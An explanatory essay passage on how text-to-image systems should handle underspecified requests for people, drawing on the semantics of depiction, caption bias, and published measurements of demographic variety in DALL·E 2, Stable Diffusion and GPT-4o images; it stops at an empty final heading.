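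Scene descriptions complicate the rule in another way. A user might ask for "a village street at dawn, with the baker opening his shop". Nobody has mentioned a baker before, and no real one exists, but "the" sounds natural because a village street plausibly has one baker. The phrase refers to the baker in the imagined scene, so a system that took every "the" as a reference to a real person would misread the request.

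### Why "any one will do" is only a rough guide

Forbes argues that "but no particular one" is a safer way to explain the unspecific reading than the phrase people often use, "any one will do". "Guercino painted a dog, any dog would do" makes little sense, because someone who invents a dog isn't choosing among dogs. "Any one will do" also leaves out unstated preferences. Mary may be looking for a man who has read Proust, but no particular one, and still reject a Proust reader who is a murderous misogynist.

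In another of the encyclopedia's cases, someone says "I want a sloop" and then turns down every boat in the harbour because they want one with a hull full of holes. Listeners may assume a normal sloop unless told otherwise, much as a waiter assumes a diner wants filet mignon cooked.

This assumption of normality matters for requests because the grammar doesn't supply all the facts about a kind. Bücking (2018), in *Painting cows from a type-logical perspective*, supposes that the bakers and the joggers are the same people. Anyone who meets a baker then meets a jogger, but an artist who paints a made-up baker hasn't thereby painted a jogger. Similarly, even if every CEO were a man, "draw a CEO" wouldn't mean "draw a man".

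The word "pope" alone doesn't rule out a woman either. Fifteenth-century woodcuts show Pope Joan, who, according to legend, disguised herself as a man and became pope, and they are pictures of a pope. A woman is still the wrong answer to a plain "draw a pope" because the user expects the picture to show the office as it has really been. A user who wants Pope Joan can ask for her. The expectation of historical accuracy is stronger for "a German soldier from 1943", because the date places the picture in a real past.

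Van Geenhoven and McNally also distinguish whether someone has a particular thing in mind from whether the description is their own. This matters when one person passes on another's request. Suppose a child asks for "an old man in a white cap" and a parent tells the illustrator, "She wants a pope." The child has no particular pope in mind, but "pope" is the parent's word. A picture of Julius II in his red velvet cap would match what the parent said but disappoint the child.

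### Three accounts of painting a penguin

Semanticists disagree about what "a penguin" contributes to "Penny painted a penguin" when no real penguin was involved.

One idea is that the sentence contains a hidden clause. This works well for some verbs. In "Physics needs some new computers soon", the word "soon" describes when the department should get the computers, which suggests an unspoken "to get". Zimmermann, in *Towards a non-propositionalist analysis of pictorial content*, looks for a similar clause in "Penny painted a penguin" and finds a problem with each candidate:

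1. Perhaps Penny painted it to be the case that a penguin exists. But if she painted a live penguin, then according to her picture a penguin heart exists too, and she didn't paint a penguin heart.
2. Perhaps the penguin also has to be in Penny's field of vision. But when Vincent van Gogh painted himself, he didn't paint himself as standing in his own field of vision.
3. Perhaps the penguin has to be in front of some unnamed viewer. But Chardin painted a glass of water, which puts H₂O molecules in front of the viewer, and he didn't paint H₂O molecules.
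4. Perhaps it also has to be visible to that viewer. But a picture needn't imply that any viewer is present in the scene.

Zimmermann therefore drops the clause and lets the object contribute a property. Roughly,

∃y [painting(y) ∧ Penny creates y ∧ Content(y) ⊑ penguin]

This means that Penny creates a painting whose content includes something with the property of being a penguin. The content consists of the things the picture shows, such as a live penguin, its front and its left eye. It doesn't include the penguin's heart, so the account avoids the first problem. The account can also explain why "painted every penguin" can only be about actual penguins. "A penguin" easily yields the property of being a penguin, but "every penguin" yields no suitable property.

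The property account has trouble with very general properties. In *A propositionalist semantics for imagination and depiction reports*, Liefke (2020) considers Uli, who is imagining a unicorn, and Ede, who is imagining a griffin. Each is imagining something, so on the property account both stand in the imagining relation to the property of being a thing. The account then implies that they are imagining the same thing, which is wrong on the natural reading. Zimmermann proposed a version of the account in 2006 that blocks this inference but, according to Liefke, later abandoned it.

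Bücking puts the ambiguity in the noun instead. A parent who points at a picture book and asks "Where is the cow?" uses "cow" for a drawn cow, so the word can apply either to animals or to depictions of them. "Paint" needs something that a painter can create, which gives "Ben painted a cow" two readings:

- Image reading: ∃x [x is a cow-depiction ∧ Ben painted x]
- Portrait reading: ∃x [x is a living cow ∧ ∃y (y depicts x ∧ Ben painted y)]

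On the portrait reading, "cow" means an animal, which nobody can create with a brush, so the listener supplies a depiction of it. Linguists call this kind of repair coercion. It also happens in "Mia enjoyed three dishes", where the listener supplies the eating but "three" still counts dishes. Bücking's evidence includes what a speaker can say next:

| Next sentence | After painting a made-up horse | After painting a real horse from the farm |
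|---|---|---|
| "It turned out beautifully." | Natural | Odd |
| "It was called Lucky." | Odd | Natural |
| "Then she cut it out and stuck it to the wall." | Natural | Odd |

Some English speakers may accept "it turned out beautifully" in both cases, taking "it" to mean the picture. German gives clearer evidence for the image reading. The pronoun takes the gender of the animal's noun, so it is neuter for a painted camel, feminine for a painted cow and masculine for a painted dog. If the pronoun stood for the unmentioned word "Bild" (picture), it would always be neuter.

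The account also corrects the rule about "every". The word must apply to cows already under discussion, but these can be painted cows. At an exhibition of cow pictures, for example, "Ben painted every cow" can mean that he made all the pictures, even if no real cow posed for them.

In Bücking's example, Bella and Mia are identical twin cows. Ben's portrait of Bella would have looked the same if he had painted Mia, but it is a portrait of Bella. This defeats an earlier version of Zimmermann's account, in which some property has to single out the animal portrayed. The version that Liefke describes avoids the objection by using the property of being that particular animal. But because the twins look alike, the picture can't show which of them has this property.

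The drawback of Bücking's account is that it makes nearly every noun for a visible thing ambiguous. Bücking does not settle where this ambiguity comes from or whether people derive the depiction meaning from the ordinary one.

For Liefke, the object contributes a scene. In *DPs and CPs in Depiction Complements* (2019), imagining a unicorn means imagining a situation with a unicorn in it. This explains why people can imagine a unicorn "in vivid detail", and why "Uli is imagining a unicorn and that a girl is riding it" can join a noun phrase to a whole clause. For painting, the analysis is roughly

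∃e [e is an act of painting by Penny, and what she paints in e is fₑ(situations with a penguin)]

The words give only the set of situations that contain a penguin. The function fₑ narrows this set to the situations that match what Penny depicted on that occasion, including the penguin's shape, the background and the light. Because fₑ depends on the act, Uli and Ede can imagine different scenes even if the words describe both only as "something".

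Without an extra assumption, Liefke's theory would allow "Penny painted every penguin" to mean that she painted a scene containing all the penguins, whichever they are. Liefke adopts Zimmermann's restriction as a condition on the verb, but this rules out the reading without explaining why it is missing. Liefke also infers that someone who imagines a girl riding a unicorn imagines a unicorn, because every situation that contains a girl riding a unicorn contains a unicorn. If the same reasoning applied to painting, the earlier problem of the penguin heart would return, since anyone who painted a live penguin would have painted a penguin heart. A defender could reply that a situation can be small enough to include the penguin's outside but not its insides.

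For someone handling requests, Bücking's account is the most useful guide to whether a picture needs a real subject. Liefke's account shows how much of a finished picture comes from the act of making it rather than from the words of the request.

### A picture of a man and a man-picture

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar distinction in *Languages of Art* (1968). "A picture of a man" sometimes relates a picture to a particular man. At other times the phrase only describes the type of picture, and "man-picture" would be clearer. Blumson, in *Intentionality and Inexistence* (2014), compares the second use to "weather-beaten", which describes a type of wear rather than a relation between an object and the weather. In this sense, a picture of Pegasus is a Pegasus-picture, so Pegasus doesn't have to exist.

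The two descriptions don't always match. Bücking imagines an artist who portrays Lucky, a stocky horse, as a circle and Rusty, a slender one, as a line. Both drawings portray horses, but nobody would call them horse-pictures. Blumson describes misinformed police who draw a wanted poster of a blond, clean-shaven criminal and show him with brown hair and a beard. The poster is a picture of the criminal and also a bearded-man-picture, which is why it misrepresents him.

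A picture of the founding fathers can therefore go wrong in two ways. A group of strangers in wigs would be a founding-fathers-picture of sorts, but it wouldn't show Washington or Jefferson. A picture that shows Washington with the wrong face or ancestry has the right subject but misrepresents him, as the poster does. When someone asks for "a CEO" with nobody in mind, only the type of picture matters.

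Goodman's distinction raises the question of what makes something a horse-picture. The obvious answer is that it looks like a horse, but this doesn't easily explain how a picture can show a horse without showing any particular horse. Blumson notes that nothing can share features with a horse in general, only with particular horses, such as the racehorse Phar Lap or Alexander the Great's Bucephalus. Goodman concluded that resemblance can't explain depiction. Blumson finds this unsatisfying, because saying that the label "horse-picture" applies doesn't explain why it applies.

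Blumson's own answer is that pictures depict states of affairs, meaning ways things are or could be. Some man's being tall is a different state of affairs from a particular man's being tall. A picture can show the general one, and resemblance still has a role because the picture and the scene can share shapes and colours. This view requires accepting that some states of affairs exist even though they aren't the case, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in New York.

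The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes a simpler solution from John Hyman. "Socrates resembles a satyr" can be true though there are no satyrs, because "resembles" there works like "is" in a description and doesn't relate Socrates to anything. A picture can resemble a horse in the same way. Hyman also distinguishes how a picture presents someone from whom it portrays. Kramskoy's portrait of Tolstoy shows a seated man with dark hair, and Repin's shows a standing man with grey hair. The marks on the canvas explain the difference in presentation, but the artist's intention normally determines that both are of Tolstoy. If an image model makes up a man who happens to look like a dentist in Leeds, the image isn't a portrait of the dentist, just as Bella's portrait isn't one of her twin.

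Most pictures of a man have to show his nose and the colour of his skin, even if he isn't meant to be anyone in particular. A story that begins "A man was waiting" can continue for pages without describing either.

### The caption problem

Image models learn phrases like "a man" largely from captions. Someone who writes the caption "a man waiting for a bus" is usually looking at a photograph of a particular man, but a user who types the same words into an image generator usually has nobody in mind. This is true even when the user asks for "a photo of a man waiting for a bus", although any real photograph would show a particular man.

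A model can learn what men look like from a photograph of a particular man, so the mismatch is harmless in that respect. But it causes a problem because caption writers, who can see the photograph, may leave out whatever details seem unremarkable.

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of CEOs, 30 of women and 70 of men. If the captions mention gender for 20 of the women but only 7 of the men, the other 73 photographs, of 10 women and 63 men, are captioned just "a CEO". A model that matched these examples exactly would draw a woman for "a CEO" about 14% of the time, although women appear in 30% of the photographs. The model would have correctly learned which pictures people caption "a CEO", but the user asked for a picture of a CEO, whether or not people would caption it that way.

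These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on caption writers mentioning gender more often when it surprises them. Developers could test the argument by training a second copy of the model on the same photographs with gender removed from every caption. If the argument is right, the share of women should rise towards 30%. Captions written by another model might leave out different details, but they would still describe a picture that already exists.

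Captions with "the" can produce the opposite mistake. In the caption "The Pope greets pilgrims", "the Pope" means Benedict XVI if the photograph is from 2008 and Francis if it is from 2014. A model that learns from both captions without their dates connects the phrase with two faces. It may then draw either man for "the Pope", even though each caption writer meant only one.

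## Why show a range, and which range

A user who types "draw a CEO" with nobody in mind will accept any CEO. That alone is not a reason to show a variety of CEOs, because drawing the same silver-haired man in a navy suit every time, for every user, would also satisfy the request.

All that follows is that the system may vary its answers. It may not do so for "the founding fathers", where new faces make the picture wrong. But permission to vary isn't a reason to vary, so the argument for a range needs more premises:

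1. Any member of the kind satisfies the request.
2. The system answers a great many people, so its makers are choosing a policy and not a single picture.
3. A policy of always showing the same sort of member misleads people who see the pictures, or fails many of the people who ask for them.
4. Spreading the answers costs little.
5. So the system should spread its answers.

The first premise comes from the meaning of the request. The other three are claims about systems and people, and any of them could turn out false.

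### One policy for everyone who asks

An illustrator commissioned to draw a doctor makes one choice, but the makers of an image model set the probabilities for everyone who types "a doctor". They can't avoid this by declining to choose, because drawing men nine times in ten is a policy even if nobody intended it.

Anthropic recommends a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Since Claude usually can't check who has sent a message, the company suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send it and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic mainly means this for requests whose answers a few senders might misuse, but the reasoning also applies to harmless ones.

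If any doctor really will do, a user who needs a picture of one for a leaflet gives up nothing when the system chooses it to balance the total across users, because the picture is a correct answer either way. The user might object that this considers users as a group instead of the person asking, who has no stake in what the next thousand users get and could fairly resent a picture chosen for that reason. This objection has force only when the user has a preference that the system could have worked out. In that case, it isn't true that any doctor will do, so the argument for a range doesn't apply.

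Users also value consistency within their own work, but this doesn't require everyone else's pictures to match. A doctor in a children's book has to be the same character on page three as on page one, and a company may want every picture on its website to look alike. In the children's book, the later requests are about a particular character, so they no longer leave the choice open. The system can keep that character fixed for one user and still draw a different doctor for the next. A developer who needs exactly repeatable output can fix the seed, the number that determines a diffusion model's starting noise. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used twenty fixed seeds to compare four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion.

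Thinking in terms of policies doesn't by itself favour a range, because "always draw the silver-haired man" is also a policy. We need the third premise to explain what is wrong with it.

### Whether a picture misleads anyone

One objection is that "misleads" is too strong a word for a series of correct answers. A picture of a male doctor doesn't state that most doctors are men, just as "a doctor lives next door" doesn't state how common that is. Viewers who draw conclusions about the profession would be making their own mistake.

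The objection is right about what pictures mean, but the third premise only needs viewers to draw the conclusion, and experiments suggest that they do. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments in the United States. In one, participants looked at six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors and estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some saw six men, drawn by Stable Diffusion XL. Others saw three men and three women, drawn by a version the researchers had adjusted. A comparison group of 135 people made the estimate without seeing any pictures.

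Compared with that group, people who saw only men gave more biased estimates, and people who saw the mixed set gave less biased ones. The same happened when the researchers asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. In the experiment on race, the mixed set reduced bias but the all-white set had no significant effect. The results did not differ significantly between pictures attributed to AI and pictures attributed to an artist.

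These participants had to record each person's apparent gender and race before making their estimate, which drew attention to the features the researchers were varying. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a second experiment that avoided this. In it, 100 people repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Afterwards, participants chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

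Six extra choices in a hundred is a modest shift, and both studies measured it in the same sitting as the exposure, so it may fade. But the exposure was very brief, and the participants knew that an AI had made the pictures. If viewers are making a mistake, the makers of image models can predict it.

The evidence also complicates the case for showing a range, because the mixed sets moved people's estimates too. If viewers treat the proportion of women in a set of pictures as information about accountants, a mixed set can also mislead them, so its proportions need their own justification.

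### What the person asking wants

The other half of the third premise is that a fixed answer fails many users. A natural objection is that people who ask for "a doctor" want the most typical doctor, so a system that varies its answers gives most of them something worse.

Interviews with 17 people in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provide some support for this. The interviewees described what they expected from requests such as "a photo of a manager", then compared ordinary AI pictures with pictures from prompts that a language model had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. They often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had expected. One interviewee pictured a scientist as a man in a white coat and huge glasses, concentrating on an experiment.

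But the details people found typical were mostly the coat, the office, the posture and the expression. The interviewees rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when describing their expectations, though their pronouns sometimes revealed an expected gender. A system can therefore keep the typical details while varying the gender and ethnicity of the people it shows. People's preferences could also change. One participant accepted a conventional set of pictures of "a beautiful person", then saw a more varied set and preferred it. Another, who had expected a Bangladeshi person to have a beard, was disappointed that the pictures of beautiful people included no men. The study had 17 interviewees, all but two of them under 35, so it can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are.

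Suppose 60% of users would prefer one type of picture and 40% another, but they don't say so. If each user gets one picture, always showing the first type pleases 60% of them. Choosing the type at random in the same 60/40 proportions pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. So when each user gets a single picture, varying the answers satisfies fewer users.

The random policy changes who loses out. Under the fixed policy, the same 40% lose every time, however often they press "regenerate". Under the random one, each of them needs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average. If the system can return several pictures at once, a set with both types satisfies everybody. Users' preferences are therefore a much stronger argument for varying the pictures within a set than for varying single pictures between attempts. The argument about misleading viewers doesn't depend on this distinction, because it concerns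 all the pictures that people see in total.

The dissatisfied 40% could often just say what they want, and for one careful user this may be the best solution. It is a weaker defence of a lopsided default, because the people whom the default leaves out have to do the extra typing. Those with no preference won't specify anything, so the default will still determine most of the pictures in circulation.

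Specifying doesn't always work either. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) found that asking image models for dark skin had a strong effect, while asking for light skin had little. They explain this by the fact that captions seldom mention light skin, which is an example of the caption problem. An earlier method, EntiGen, adds such words to prompts to produce an even spread of skin tones, but 93% of its pictures of people in low-status jobs showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis's own method also relies on wording and came much closer to an even spread, but a user who adds one phrase can't count on getting what it describes.

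### What a range costs

Producing a range takes little computing time. Nizam and Davis's system gets the proportions of different groups from a language model, writes a separate prompt for each group, and divides the pictures among the groups in those proportions. The language model adds 300 to 500 milliseconds for each new prompt, and the system can store the result for reuse.

The greater risk is that the system damages the rest of the picture. In Barve and colleagues' study, the rewritten prompts turned "a CEO" into a group of people around a conference table. A user who needed one CEO would find that worse than a stereotype. "A Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, which replaces one narrow idea of Bangladesh with another. "A musician" was still a black man with a guitar, now on a concert stage instead of in a studio. The researchers' index of stereotyping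 fell by 69% for occupations, even though the main figure's gender and race often stayed the same. In such cases the user puts up with a rewritten request without getting a wider range.

A more careful rewrite would add only "a woman" or "a man". That should do little harm, but even a small addition might change the clothes or the background along with the person. Nizam and Davis mention this risk but didn't test for it. The fourth premise is plausible for an open kind with a light rewrite, but false for a heavy rewrite. For a fixed group such as the founding fathers, the argument already fails at the first premise.

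### Leaving it open, or showing the options

A single picture can also avoid favouring one sort of boss if it shows a stick figure or a person from behind. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". It treats the picture as a model of what the user meant, so the picture should leave open whatever the words left open.

The standard is exacting. Other things being equal, a picture is better if it is consistent with all and only the scenes that the description is consistent with. If W(T) is the set of scenes that fit the text and W(I) the set that fit the picture, the ideal is

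W(I) = W(T)

A picture of "a boss" who is plainly a woman does less well on "all", because the text also fits male bosses, while a picture so blurred that it might not show a boss does less well on "only".

Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest blurring everything outside the foreground, as a camera lens does, so that objects nobody mentioned stay indistinct. These methods suit some purposes better than others. A person shown from behind still has visible hair, build and clothing, and someone who wants a portrait for a brochure can't use a stick figure.

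Words and pictures leave different things open. "A cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard" doesn't settle which animal is on the skateboard, but a picture more or less has to put the cat there, or the mouse, or both. Blurring the skateboard until nobody can tell would ruin the picture. Similarly, "the man picked up the bat" doesn't settle whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but a picture more or less has to show one or the other.

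A varied set, or "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", handles these cases by showing the cat on the skateboard in one picture and the mouse in another. Hutchinson and colleagues think this will generally be more workable if the system can return more than one picture. They also see no need to choose between the two approaches. A set for "a boss" could include varied faces alongside a stick figure and someone seen from behind. With either approach, the picture has to show whatever the user did specify, so a viewer should be able to count eight buildings if the request is for "eight tall buildings".

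They leave open how to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and what space of possibilities a set should represent. Even an agreed list of possibilities wouldn't be enough, because a system that answers millions of people also needs to settle how often each one should appear. A set of a hundred pictures of bosses covers the possibility of a female boss whether it includes one woman or fifty.

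### Five ranges for "a doctor"

There are at least five candidates for how often the doctor should be a woman:

- Equal shares for each group, whatever the profession looks like. AlDahoul and colleagues call this perhaps the most intuitive target.
- The world's population, which OpenAI named as its aim when it changed DALL·E 2 in 2022.
- The profession as it is today.
- The profession in the user's own country.
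- The training data, which is the closest thing to leaving the model alone.

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, reports that women made up more than half of doctors on average across its members for the first time in 2023. In the UK, 164,440 women and 164,195 men had a licence to practise in February 2025, according to the General Medical Council's *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK*. In the United States, women were 40.9% of physicians in 2024, according to Data USA, a website that compiles public statistics. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion, found women in 40.8% of the training images it examined for "doctor".

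| Range to match | Women in 100 pictures of "a doctor" |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 |
| The world's population | About 50 |
| The profession, OECD average | More than 50 |
| The profession in Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania | More than 70 |
| The profession in the United Kingdom | 50 |
| The profession in the United States | 41 |
| The profession in Japan or Korea | About 25 |
| Stable Diffusion's training images | 41 |

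These targets disagree enough to reverse a verdict. Nizam and Davis score a set of pictures by taking the difference between the actual and the intended share of each group, squaring it and adding up the results:

Alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the pictures and qᵢ is its share in the target, so zero is a perfect match. The paper applies the formula to skin tone, but it works for gender too. If a model draws 41 women and 59 men, its error is zero when the target is the American profession, which is 41% women. The same pictures have an error of 2 × 0.09², or about 0.016, against equal shares. The error is about 0.05 against Japan's 25%, because there are too many women, and about 0.17 against a Baltic target of 70%, because there are too few.

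Several of the rows agree on half, but this is partly luck, and the agreement doesn't extend to ethnicity. The General Medical Council reports that the United Kingdom now has more doctors from ethnic minorities than white doctors, although most people in the country are white. According to the Medical Women's Federation's *Women doctors now in the majority across the UK*, only 20% of licensed doctors are white men. AlDahoul and colleagues' target of equal shares across two genders and six racial groups would make them one in twelve, or about 8%. Matching the world's population would produce a different share again, since most people live in Asia. "Match the user's country" could mean matching its doctors or its whole population, and the two can look quite different.

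Even "the profession today" doesn't give a single figure, because the share of women varies within a profession. Women are 63% of British doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology but 16.9% in surgery. If an image model places "a doctor" in an operating theatre when the request didn't mention one, it is unclear whether the right share of women is still 50% or has fallen to 17%. Gupta and Brown met the same problem when comparing pictures with American employment statistics. Women are 29% of "cleaners" if the word means janitors, 89% if it means maids and housekeepers, and 46% if it means both. They are 48% of "scientists" overall, but about 20% of physicists and about 75% of psychologists.

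Using the proportions in the training data is also a choice, though a less visible one. Those proportions depend on which pictures people happened to publish and label, and nobody selected the pictures to represent the medical profession. The share of women matches the American figure for doctors, but that is not a good reason to use it, because the training images of CEOs showed 15% women, while the American statistics that Gupta and Brown use give 31%. A model also doesn't reliably reproduce its training data if left alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women in 8.8% to 53.4% of its pictures of doctors, depending on which of four prompts the researchers used.

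### Matching the world and departing from it

The best argument for matching the world is that some pictures are supposed to show it. Baum and Villasenor want repeated pictures of "a successful person" to be diverse in the aggregate, but they also hold that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik or Tokyo should reflect the mix of people who live there. The experiments on viewers also support this, because if people learn from the proportions they see, they will learn something true from accurate ones. Outsiders can also check the result against official statistics, but checking is harder when a company sets its own ideal.

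Some statistics, however, measure the wrong thing. Nizam and Davis included "a person suspected of a crime" among their prompts but refused to use arrest records as a target, because arrests partly reflect where and how the police work. For such prompts, their system aims for equal shares of six skin types. It does the same for "a smiling person", for which no reliable figures exist.

Matching can also make small groups disappear through rounding. In one of Nizam and Davis's examples, the language model returned a target for "doctor" of 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% black and 19.3% other. The system converts these percentages into whole numbers of pictures, which gives 11, 4, 1 and 4 for a set of twenty. For a set of four it gives 2, 1, 0 and 1, so if every user received a set of four, none of them would see a black doctor. If the system instead drew each picture's group at random, about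 21% of sets of four would include at least one.

Another argument is that pictures help shape who enters a profession. AlDahoul and colleagues cite research suggesting that seeing women in scientific roles can encourage girls to pursue them. Today's workforce also reflects past admissions. Women were 60% of new British medical students in 2023/24, so a picture that matches this year's doctors will gradually go out of date. This supports showing more women than a male-dominated profession has now, but it doesn't establish how many more.

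Equal shares give a definite number without statistics, but they need a list of groups. The face dataset that AlDahoul and colleagues used has seven groups and lists East Asian and Southeast Asian people separately. The researchers merged those two, leaving six. With equal shares, people from the two regions together would appear in two sevenths (29%) of the pictures of doctors under the original list and one sixth (17%) under the shorter one, even though nothing about doctors had changed. Equal shares can also misinform. Women hold about 4% of American construction jobs, so viewers who learned from pictures split evenly between men and women would overestimate that figure more than tenfold.

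Nizam and Davis respond by letting the user declare the target and recording it so that others can inspect and dispute it. This is an improvement for a designer producing two hundred pictures, but most people who want one picture of a doctor will never open the setting, so the system still needs a default. Their default is worldwide statistics where the language model can find them and equal shares where it can't, and choosing that default takes a side in the dispute.

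Gupta and Brown's results for pilots show that the choice of range can change which model does better. Women are 9% of American pilots. Three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew women in 12% to 20% of their pictures of pilots, and a newer one, SD 3 Medium, did so in 2%. Gupta and Brown call this a notable regression, and it plainly is if the target is equal numbers of men and women. But if the target is the actual workforce, SD 3 Medium is 7 points off, which is closer than the older version that drew 20% women and is 11 points off.

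A more sensible test may be whether the share falls between the two targets. There are good arguments for both an accurate picture of the profession and an even split, so any share of female pilots from 9% to 50% is defensible, but 2% is not. By the same test, a model can draw anywhere from 50% to 82% of American social workers as women. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew 22%, which neither argument supports.

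## One stereotype where many answers fit: images

Image search results misrepresented the share of women in some jobs before image generators existed. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compares the share of women in Google image results with American employment statistics. It uses the top 100 results for each job, collected in July 2013, and covers 45 jobs whose pictures could be labelled reliably. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington (2015). For authors, the figures were 25% and 56%. The results for telemarketers overrepresented women, who were 64% of the people pictured but only half of those in the workforce.

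These were among the worst cases. For nearly half of the jobs, the share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of the share in the statistics. On average, a job held equally by men and women would have had about 45% women in its results.

A search engine also shows many results at once, so someone who searched for "CEO" in 2013 could scroll until a woman appeared. When a user asks an image generator for one picture, that picture is the only result they see.

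Kay and colleagues also found that when people chose a picture to represent a job, they preferred ones that matched the stereotype. If website editors choose the same way, the pictures they publish will be more stereotyped than the ones they chose from, and image models learn from published pictures.

### The DALL·E 2 change

OpenAI began showing its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited number of people in April 2022, and early users complained that its pictures were biased. In July, OpenAI announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender. The example in that announcement was "firefighter", and a later announcement used "CEO".

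The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The system had apparently added these words to the end of the prompts, and the image model drew them as the text on the signs. A spokesperson then told New Scientist that OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022).

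OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it didn't give the underlying numbers. If the figure compares two percentages, the earlier one was at most about 8%, because 12 times 8% is 96%. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit too, and would leave most users seeing little variety.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" because it did not change the culture behind the training data. It also left the image model's defaults in place, so they return whenever the system fails to add the right words.

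### What OpenAI measured in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on underspecified prompts. Some were for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others were for a group, such as "three construction workers". OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and recorded the apparent gender, race and skin tone of the people in the pictures.

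The table gives DALL·E 3's figure first and 4o's second. A prompt had mixed results if its 20 runs produced more than one gender, race or skin tone. Entropy measures how evenly the results are spread, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if every category is equally common.

| Prompts | Most common result | Prompts with mixed results | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, gender | Men: 86% → 79% | 35% → 46% | 0.17 → 0.27 |
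| Group, gender | Men: 61% → 56% | 95% → 100% | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| One person, race | White: 90% → 67% | 52% → 85% | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| Group, race | White: 81% → 64% | 80% → 100% | 0.27 → 0.50 |
| One person, skin tone | Light: 90% → 59% | 61% → 96% | 0.18 → 0.50 |
| Group, skin tone | Light: 88% → 62% | 89% → 100% | 0.26 → 0.61 |

The newer system did better on every measure, but its improvement on race was uneven. In pictures of one person, the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin stayed at 0%. OpenAI says its figures don't imply a single correct balance. It tested groups such as the founding fathers separately, because any variation in those pictures is a mistake.

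### Why pooled figures hide repetition

The other two columns of the table show that, for most prompts, a model that draws women 21% of the time overall does not show a user a woman about once in every five tries.

For two categories with shares p and q, entropy is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

With 79% men and 21% women, this gives

H = 0.79 × 0.34 + 0.21 × 2.25 ≈ 0.74

OpenAI reported 0.27. It doesn't spell out the calculation, but it describes working out the shares among pictures made from the same prompt, which suggests that it calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged. The average can be much lower than the entropy of the pooled pictures, as two imaginary models show. Each receives 100 prompts:

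- One draws 79% men and 21% women for every prompt. Its entropy is 0.74 for each prompt, so the average is also 0.74.
- The other draws only men for 79 of the prompts and only women for the remaining 21. Its entropy is 0 for each prompt, so the average is 0.

Both models produce 79% men overall. If a user asks for a doctor and gets a man, trying again has a reasonable chance of producing a woman with the first model, but the second will produce a man every time.

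The share of prompts with mixed results supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on how OpenAI calculated the entropy. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman on each run, 20 runs would produce only men with probability 0.79²⁰, or about 1%, so about 99% of prompts would give both genders. The actual figure was 46%, which means the odds must differ greatly from prompt to prompt.

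One set of numbers that roughly fits all three results is easy to construct. Suppose that out of 100 prompts:

- 46 give only men
- 8 give only women
- 37 give 17 men and 3 women
- 9 give 17 women and 3 men

This produces 21% women overall, mixed results for 46 prompts and an average entropy of 0.28. OpenAI didn't publish results for each prompt, so the real pattern may be different. But 54% of its prompts did give a single gender 20 times in a row.

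Even the prompts with mixed results may not be very varied, because one woman in 20 pictures is enough to count as mixed. A prompt that produces a woman only 5% of the time would count as mixed in about 64% of sets of 20. OpenAI notes that more runs would improve the score.

Race was less closely tied to the prompt than gender was. If OpenAI scaled its entropy for seven racial groups, the pooled shares for one person give an entropy of about 0.53. The reported figure, 0.36, is about two-thirds of that, while for gender the reported figure is only about a third of the pooled one. A user who pressed "regenerate" was therefore more likely to see the person's race change than their gender.

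Prompts for groups gave very different results. A pooled split of 56% men and 44% women has an entropy of 0.99, close to the reported 0.95, so most group prompts must have produced a fairly even mix. An entropy of 0.95 corresponds to a split of about 63% to 37%, which the larger number of people drawn can't explain by itself. Twenty pictures of three workers show sixty people, which makes it easier to get at least one man and one woman but doesn't make a lopsided split even. Unless OpenAI chose very different jobs for the two sets of prompts, 4o could draw women in these roles but often didn't when drawing only one person.

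### Newer systems

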